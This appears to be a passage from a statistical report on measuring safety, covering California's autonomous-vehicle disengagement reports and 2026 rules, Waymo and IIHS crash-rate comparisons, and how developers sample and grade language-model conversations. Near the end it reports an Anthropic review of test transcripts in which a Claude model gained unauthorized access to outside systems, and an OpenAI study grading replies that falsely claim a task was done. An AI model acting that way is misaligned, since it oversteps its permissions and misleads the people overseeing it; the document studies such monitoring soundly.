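The reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and systems that do only part of the driving, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also left out all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. This gap grew as the technology succeeded. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor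 Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That is about 22 million miles a year, while Waymo's last annual report covered 3.3 million.

### The last full year

Between December 2024 and November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, 4.192 million of them without a driver. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives the figures for three companies.

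| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, owned by Amazon | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, a partner of Uber | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance does not explain these differences. If disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate per mile, the 95% interval for Zoox runs from one in about 39,000 miles to one in 99,000, and Waymo's runs from one in 17,000 to one in 22,000. The rates are less certain for companies that test little. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* reports that AutoX had one disengagement in 50,100 miles in 2021. A second disengagement would have halved its miles per disengagement, and its 95% interval runs from one in 9,000 miles to one in about 2 million.

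The spread over the years is much wider. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles, or one every 1.3 miles (Claims Journal, 2018). In 2022, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise reported one about every 96,000 miles. Cruise's rate was more than 70,000 times lower, but its car is unlikely to have been that much safer.

### Why the rate is not a failure rate

Companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* points out that what counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies. The instruction is sensible because a driver who waits until a crash is certain will often be too late. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that drivers in the California trials took 0.83 seconds on average to take control after a disengagement, and a car at 35 miles an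 hour travels 13 metres in that time.

However, more cautious crews disengage the system more often. Suppose two crews test the same car, which would crash ten times per million miles if no one intervened.

| Per million miles | Cautious crew | Relaxed crew |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 10 | 8 |
| Takeovers that were unnecessary | 190 | 32 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 25,000 |

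The relaxed crew reports five times as many miles per disengagement but has two crashes. The figure also changes little when the car improves. If engineers halve the number of dangerous situations, the cautious crew's figure rises only from 5,000 miles to about 5,130. Unnecessary takeovers hide changes in the car, just as a grader's false flags hide changes in a language model.

Each company decides which takeovers count as disengagements, according to The Robot Report. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a commentary on the 2021 data, suggests that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement are probably trying to count only the takeovers that mattered for safety, while the others may be counting more. The California DMV has also described the rule in two ways. The legal text covers failures and takeovers that safety required, but the DMV's *Final Statement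 of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the past requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the legal text would report fewer disengagements than one that followed the broader description.

Miles per disengagement also depends on where a company tests. Suppose a car disengages once every 2,000 miles on city streets and once every 50,000 on freeways. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city will report about 2,200 miles per disengagement. If it does 90% on freeways, it will report about 14,700 for the same car.

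A takeover also does not show that a crash would have followed without it. According to Robohub, Google replayed every disengagement in a simulator to check. This is the right thing to test, but the result depends on how the simulated pedestrian or driver reacts, and nobody observed how the real one would have reacted. Real counts can't settle the matter either. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* summarizes a study by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes from the California programme. That is roughly 1,300 disengagements per crash, but the ratio does not show how many takeovers would otherwise have ended in a crash. The takeovers prevented an unknown number of crashes, and a test car can be hit from behind without disengaging.

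Occasionally the disengagement itself creates the danger. In October 2021, small rounding errors shut down the driving system of a Pony.AI test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Other mistakes cause no disengagement because neither the system nor the driver notices them. For example, if a car misses a stop sign at an empty crossing while its driver looks away, those miles still count as safe.

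### What the reports are good for

Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a "selective snapshot" but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. They are most useful for tracking one company over time, because definitions, training and test routes probably differ less from year to year within a company than they do between companies. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,596 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018, which Waymo (2019) presented as a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate.

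A trend in the disengagement rate can still mislead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust an unchanged system more, or because engineers alter the threshold at which the system gives up control. Apple's miles per disengagement rose from about one to 118 in a single year, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. Nuro's fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog took this as a sign that Nuro's cars were not ready for passengers, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could also have caused the drop.

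Waymo's longer record shows how the purpose of testing affects the trend. The company reported 19,234 miles per disengagement for 2025, only about 1.7 times its 2018 figure, although it had built up a large driverless taxi service in between. Waymo probably moved much of its routine driving to its deployment permit, leaving the test cars to handle new software and difficult places. If so, the reports increasingly covered the hardest part of its driving.

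The descriptions of each event may be more useful than the rate. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, cleaned the reports from 2014 to 2019 so that researchers could study trends and causes. One earlier review of the companies' files found that software problems were the most common cause. Some companies gave detailed causes, though others gave hardly any. According to *Safety Case Templates*, finding the underlying fault would require the car's own logs, which the DMV did not publish.

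*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) discusses a survey in which disengagements started by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers stayed frequent. The paper attributes this to a continuing lack of trust in the technology. But drivers would also keep taking over if the cars still made mistakes that their software didn't detect, and it's impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the counts alone.

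Dixit and colleagues found a strong correlation between accidents and autonomous miles. This correlation could arise because cars that drive more have more chances to crash, so it does not show that a company with frequent disengagements has a higher crash rate. The DMV said that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Cruise

Cruise had one of the best trends in the data. Its miles per disengagement rose from 1,254 in 2017 to 5,205 in 2018 (The Robot Report) and to 28,520 in 2020. For 2022 it reported nine disengagements in more than 863,000 miles. That December, Cruise (2022) cited nearly five million total miles, over 600,000 of them driverless, in a filing to expand its driverless taxi service.

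According to the State Assembly's paper, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck in August 2023, days after the company won approval to run its commercial service around the clock. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV acted against Cruise's permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later ended the taxi service.

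The low disengagement rate could not have predicted this crash, partly because the sequence of events was so unusual. If something like it happens once in five million miles, a test of 863,000 miles has an 84% chance of not including it, and a test of five million miles still has a 37% chance of not including it. A safety driver would also probably have kept the car still after the impact, and Cruise's disengagement count for the year would have gone up by one.

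Disengagement counts also capture the car's kind of mistake poorly. The car kept driving when it should have stayed still, and nothing prompts a system to hand over control if it doesn't recognize its mistake. The cars that stalled in August were a different problem, because a driverless car can block a street without anyone taking the wheel. No count of driving errors can predict whether a company will be open with its regulator.

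Waymo and Cruise both reported about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles in the two years to November 2019, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). Waymo went on to run a large driverless service, while Cruise lost its permits.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting. The industry had opposed expanding it, arguing that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, and the DMV agreed that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Order to Adopt* replaces the reports with four kinds of data.

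| Data | What a company reports | Driving covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing with a driver; deployment |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing; deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or higher | Testing with or without a driver |
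| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode | All testing; deployment |

Companies must file these reports monthly for test cars, a requirement that began 120 days after the rules took effect. They must also submit crash reports in the federal format, whichever permit they hold.

A takeover made only out of caution no longer counts, which removes much of the difference between the two crews in the example. Companies also can't leave out a system failure just because a simulation predicts it would have been harmless. But they still have to decide what a malfunction is. Suppose every sensor and program works as designed, but the car misjudges a cyclist and the driver takes over. One company may call this a system failure, and another may call it ordinary supervision. These errors of judgement are among the most important things to know about a car that learned to drive from data.

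Hard braking leaves less room for interpretation because the car's instruments can measure it. Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so a reportable event requires slightly harder or longer braking than those two minimums. The DMV revised its original threshold because it feared that reports of harmless, appropriate braking would mislead the public. The new threshold still catches some correct decisions, such as an emergency stop for a child. It misses any failure to brake for a pedestrian, because that produces no braking event. Each report must name the object the system perceived or state "no recognized object", which should help engineers find cars that brake for nothing.

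The immobilization reports cover stops like those Cruise's cars had in August 2023. They record how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres at the same time. The last item can reveal a shared cause that a simple count would not show. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

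Mileage from deployed cars may be the most useful addition, because outsiders can use it to turn counts into rates. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, notes that no national rule requires companies to report their miles and that most release few figures or none. The DMV also gained the power to restrict a fleet without suspending its permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

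### What 50,000 miles can show

The new rules also require a company with light vehicles to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it tests without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it applies for deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Ten cars that each drive eight hours a day at 25 miles an hour can cover 50,000 miles in 25 days.

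Suppose that they do so without a crash. By the zero-failure bound, the 95% ceiling on the crash rate is

3/50,000 = 60 crashes per million miles,

or one in about 16,700 miles. A fleet that crashed at that rate over the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove would have about 3,700 crashes. For deaths, the same 50,000 miles give the same ceiling, which is about 5,500 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles per phase, which lowers the ceiling to 6 per million. To extend a driverless testing permit to a new area or type of road, a company with light vehicles needs 25,000 miles with a safety driver, which can rule out only rates above 120 per million.

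An applicant must also submit reports of crashes, system failures and braking events, along with a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The mileage mainly ensures that this argument rests on some experience of the roads in question. The DMV does not present the mileage as proof of safety, and the rules set no maximum number of crashes.

With a safety driver, the ceiling of 60 crashes per million miles applies to the car and driver together. If the driver prevented three crashes in those 50,000 miles, the car alone would have crashed at a rate of about 60 per million, and the crash record would still be clean. The driverless phase tests the car by itself, but a second clean 50,000 miles gives the same ceiling. Adding the two distances to get 30 per million would assume that the safety driver made no difference.

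## Crash rates of driverless taxis

Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over to prevent a crash. Companies measure this driving in rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. These figures, announced on September 24, 2026, were still Waymo's latest in late November.

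The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
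| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo takes the severity of serious crashes from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report, so the count of three may rise. A fourth crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

People drive billions of miles in these cities, so random variation in the human crash data adds little uncertainty. Errors in converting those data into a human benchmark could add much more, and none of the intervals in the table account for them.

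### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the miles driven by both vehicles are in the total. In 2022, US drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

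Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, though some of those probably go unreported too.

The last step adjusts the benchmark for where the taxis drive, using the same kind of reweighting that corrects a test for a different mix of inputs. Waymo divides each city into areas of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each area by that area's share of Waymo's miles. Taxis do more of their driving in dense areas, where crash rates are higher. On data through July 2024, this adjustment raised the benchmark by 29% for injury crashes and 18% for airbag deployments (Waymo, 2025).

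Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make the reduction look much larger. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 697 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would be 74% fewer. If the area weighting were also removed, assuming it had the same effect as in 2024, the benchmark would fall to 540 and Waymo would still have 66% fewer crashes. Waymo's announcement says that at least 841 people avoided injuries, which is the difference between 1,024 and 183, counting one injured person per crash. Without the two adjustments, the difference would be about 357.

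The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo says its fleet does proportionally about four times as much overnight driving as the average person, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

The human benchmark also explains most of the difference between cities in Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), although its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix.

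### Three cities with no serious-injury crashes

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it reports 100% fewer of them in each city. The zero-failure bound shows how different these three results are.

| | Los Angeles | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 67.1 million | 21.1 million | 8.6 million |
| Human benchmark, per million miles | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
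| Crashes expected at the human rate | 10.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Chance of no crashes at the human rate | 0.004% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate, which is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, a fleet with the same serious crash rate as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes. The upper bound there is above the human rate, so the cars could be slightly worse than human drivers despite having "100% fewer" serious crashes. Ruling that out would take about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash. At its April to June 2026 pace, the Atlanta fleet would reach that distance in almost five more months.

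The Austin result is borderline. Its one-sided upper bound of 0.14 is below the benchmark of 0.17, but the two-sided intervals that Waymo uses for crash rates give an upper limit of 0.175, just above the benchmark.

### An independent reading of the crash reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, these reports included almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such contact to the police, so comparing the raw counts would overstate how often driverless cars crash relative to human drivers.

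For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the description of every crash. They removed duplicates from 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, its automation was off or there was no real crash, and two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

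For each of the remaining 736 incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the answer was probably no. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the unresolved cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and counted every maybe as a yes.

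This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same years and urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The paper gives no intervals for single cities, but the counts are enough to calculate them.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
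|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but it would take many mistakes to change the overall result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. The researchers rejected 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, and 139 of those rejections (45%) would have to be wrong for Waymo's crash rate to equal the human rate.

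Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. These signs appeared in 16% of the incidents they had marked "no", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 68% of those marked "yes". They inferred that they had probably counted too many crashes. But the same percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. If the percentages also hold for driverless Waymo cars, police were involved in about 83 of their incidents, which would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate rather than 68% lower. Police may also attend a minor collision only because a driverless car is blocking the road.

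The descriptions also have gaps, because the companies write them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to code a larger set of the federal reports. In at least 237 of 512 crashes where the report form named a police agency, the written description did not mention the police. The model's coding also tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's coding of the description matched in only seven.

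Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is relevant to the common suspicion that driverless cars brake so abruptly that people run into them, but it comes from 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's own larger count includes 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The reduction was smaller than for crashes at intersections (15 against 404), so rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

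### Why the Austin figures differ

IIHS put Waymo's crash rate in Austin slightly above the human rate, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles in 2024. One crash would have put the rate 48% below the human rate, and three would have put it 55% above. The published difference is 3% in the paper's text, which matches the rounded rates, and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which matches the unrounded rates.

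Waymo's figure covers 21.1 million miles through June 2026, 38 times the distance in the IIHS comparison, and is based on about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68. The two comparisons also use different methods. IIHS included crashes with only property damage, used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, and didn't correct for unreported crashes. Neither of the two Austin crashes it counted caused an injury. The results are compatible, but Waymo's is much stronger evidence about its cars in Austin because it covers far more miles.

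The disagreement about San Francisco is harder to dismiss, because there were 25 crashes there. IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap exists because the 35% figure isn't limited to injury crashes. For those, IIHS found a rate about 75% lower. Much of the rest is probably due to geography. The IIHS human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city, where people crash more often. Waymo also says that California's police records leave out many crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

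### Cars with nobody inside

A car without a driver carries one fewer person who could be injured, and between trips it is often empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human-driven crashes cause an injury. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 44% when someone was inside the automated car.

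Jang's shares allow only a rough estimate of how much of Waymo's reduction depends on empty cars, because they come from just 167 crashes across several companies. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured someone as often as those with passengers did, its 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72% fewer than the benchmark. Waymo replies to the same objection by pointing to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Deployments in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

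Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's reported rates, the number of injury crashes would rise only if its taxis drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Chosen cities and surface streets

Waymo's figures cover five metropolitan areas, although by July 2026 the public could use its taxis in more than ten cities. The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

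The benchmark comes from the same cities and kinds of road as Waymo's crash data, so the comparison is fair for that driving. It does not show that the cars would have the same advantage elsewhere. For example, none of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no information about driving in it. Waymo expects its approval process to produce similar results in new places, but that expectation will have to be tested against crash data from those places.

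The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a taxi replaces average driving, but a city might also want to know whether the taxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### One rate for many versions of the software

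Waymo pools all its rider-only miles since 2020, although it has changed the software many times, so a bad update could barely change the pooled rate. Suppose that the injury-crash rate was 0.67 per million miles over 270 million miles, and that an update then made it four times as high for the next 10 million, which is about two and a half weeks of driving at the pace of spring 2026. The fleet would have 27 injury crashes in that period instead of seven, but the pooled rate would rise only to 0.74, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 80%.

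Waymo replies that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part. The first point is right. In the four cities with figures for both dates, about 35% of all miles through June 2026 were driven in that year. The argument about too few crashes was stronger when the fleet was small.

Comparing successive data releases gives a partial check on newer software. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. By June, the expected number for human drivers had risen to 58, and Waymo still had three. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles in those three months without another recorded serious crash, which puts an upper bound of 0.059 per million miles on its rate for that period, well below the average benchmark of 0.21. Crashes still waiting for a police report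 could change this. The estimated reduction relative to human drivers rose from 94% to 95%, but this is not evidence that the cars improved, because three months without a serious crash would have been about as likely as not at their earlier rate.

The injury-crash rate shows no clear trend either. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023, and the rate for the whole record through June 2026 is 0.67. But the early figure is based on about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 1.2. Since October 2024, Waymo has also counted reported injuries of unknown severity. In the IIHS data, the rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about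 one time in five.

### Deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes. It does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

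The small number of expected fatal crashes supports this caution. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so only a count of zero or one would show, at the usual 5% level, that the fleet is less deadly. Even if the cars were 80% less deadly, they would have a one-in-three chance of failing this test by having two or more. Waymo has nearly reached 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without any deaths.

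Waymo offers indirect evidence from a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulation can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause, because it was based on crashes that human drivers had.

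### Harm without a collision

The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Delays like this rarely appear in the federal crash data. Waymo points out that its record includes collisions with its cars when they are stopped in the road, but a patient can die because an ambulance arrives late, even without a collision.

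California's new immobilization reports should help measure such delays there, though not in Texas. Even with complete reports, a blocked ambulance and a broken leg would be hard to combine in one rate, so cities will need to look at the figures for both delays and injuries.

### Miles from the company

Both the Waymo and the IIHS comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo supplied, so the IIHS study is independent only in how it judged crashes. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion. For Waymo's injury-crash rate to equal the benchmark in its own comparison, the company would have to have overstated its mileage by a factor of 5.6. The corresponding factor for the IIHS comparison is 3.2.

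Outsiders can also use other records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated crash rates in San Francisco from mileage that Waymo and Cruise had filed with California's utilities commission, and found a higher rate for Cruise. Insurance claims provide a check on the crash data because the claimants don't work for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The study, in which Waymo took part, covered 25.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

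Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for most other operators. IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, which publishes no driverless mileage, and another 10 involving smaller operators. Zoox's rate would be more than twice the human rate if its crashes had happened over one million miles, but about a quarter of the human rate if they had happened over ten million. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver, against Waymo's 64, but released too little mileage data for IIHS to include it in the comparison.

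A crash count without mileage can also mislead when a fleet is growing. In *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, Enrico (2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile had fallen.

Jang compares the types of crash instead of the crash rates, which does not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a share of driverless crashes that was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes, depending on the definitions. This comparison can include every company that files federal reports, but it does not measure how often a company's cars crash. A company could have the same mix of crashes at ten times the rate. NHTSA could make it possible to calculate rates by requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each city, with and without a driver, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

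## Language models observed in use

An unsafe answer from a language model is harder to find than a car crash, which leaves a damaged car and often a police report. The answer is only a few lines of text among millions of ordinary conversations. Developers usually look for unsafe answers by sampling conversations and having another language model grade them.

### Sampling and grading conversations

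In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how they measure failures in ChatGPT at OpenAI. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5, as the grader, checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. These included forbidden content, such as help with self-harm, and deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. The unit of measurement is the turn, meaning one reply by the model.

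Privacy rules limit the sample to conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use them to improve its models. The sample also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, and other companies' applications, which reach the models through a separate developer interface. Conversations with attached files are excluded for technical reasons. Software removed account identifiers and personal details from the remaining conversations.

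People who want to hide something may prefer temporary chats, so the missing conversations may differ from the others. Suppose that they make up a tenth of all turns and that replies helping with self-harm are ten times as common in them. GPT-5.4's measured rate is 3.7 such replies per 100,000 turns, so its overall rate would be 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.1 × 37, or 7.0.

Rare cases are also hard to pick out. As in refusal tests, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to screening for a rare disease. Reading the flagged conversations removes the false flags but does not reveal the cases the grader missed.

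Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search can miss incidents. The company searched its own test transcripts, not its customers' conversations, for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

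The second scan found all four known incidents, which is good evidence that it works, but four is a small number. If they were a random sample of all such incidents, a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴), so the result does not rule out a catch rate that low at 95% confidence.

### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people show both kinds of sign, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

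These are counts of people in distress, not of unsafe replies. They are also sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 for suicidal planning, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The same announcement reports how an updated GPT-5 model performed on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Compliance means a reply fully meets OpenAI's guidelines.

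| Area | Compliance on difficult conversations, before and after the update | Fall in failures on difficult conversations | Estimated fall in failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 9% failure rate therefore can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. The improvement doesn't carry over exactly either, because in two of the three areas failures fell more on the difficult conversations than in traffic.

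The standard itself is uncertain, because the clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier that perfectly imitated one clinician would still disagree with another on about a quarter of the replies.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's announcement gives how much failures in traffic fell, but not the failure rate. Williams and colleagues report rates for later models and compare them with results on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models failed.

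| Kind of failure | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Unsafe replies per 100,000 turns in traffic, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

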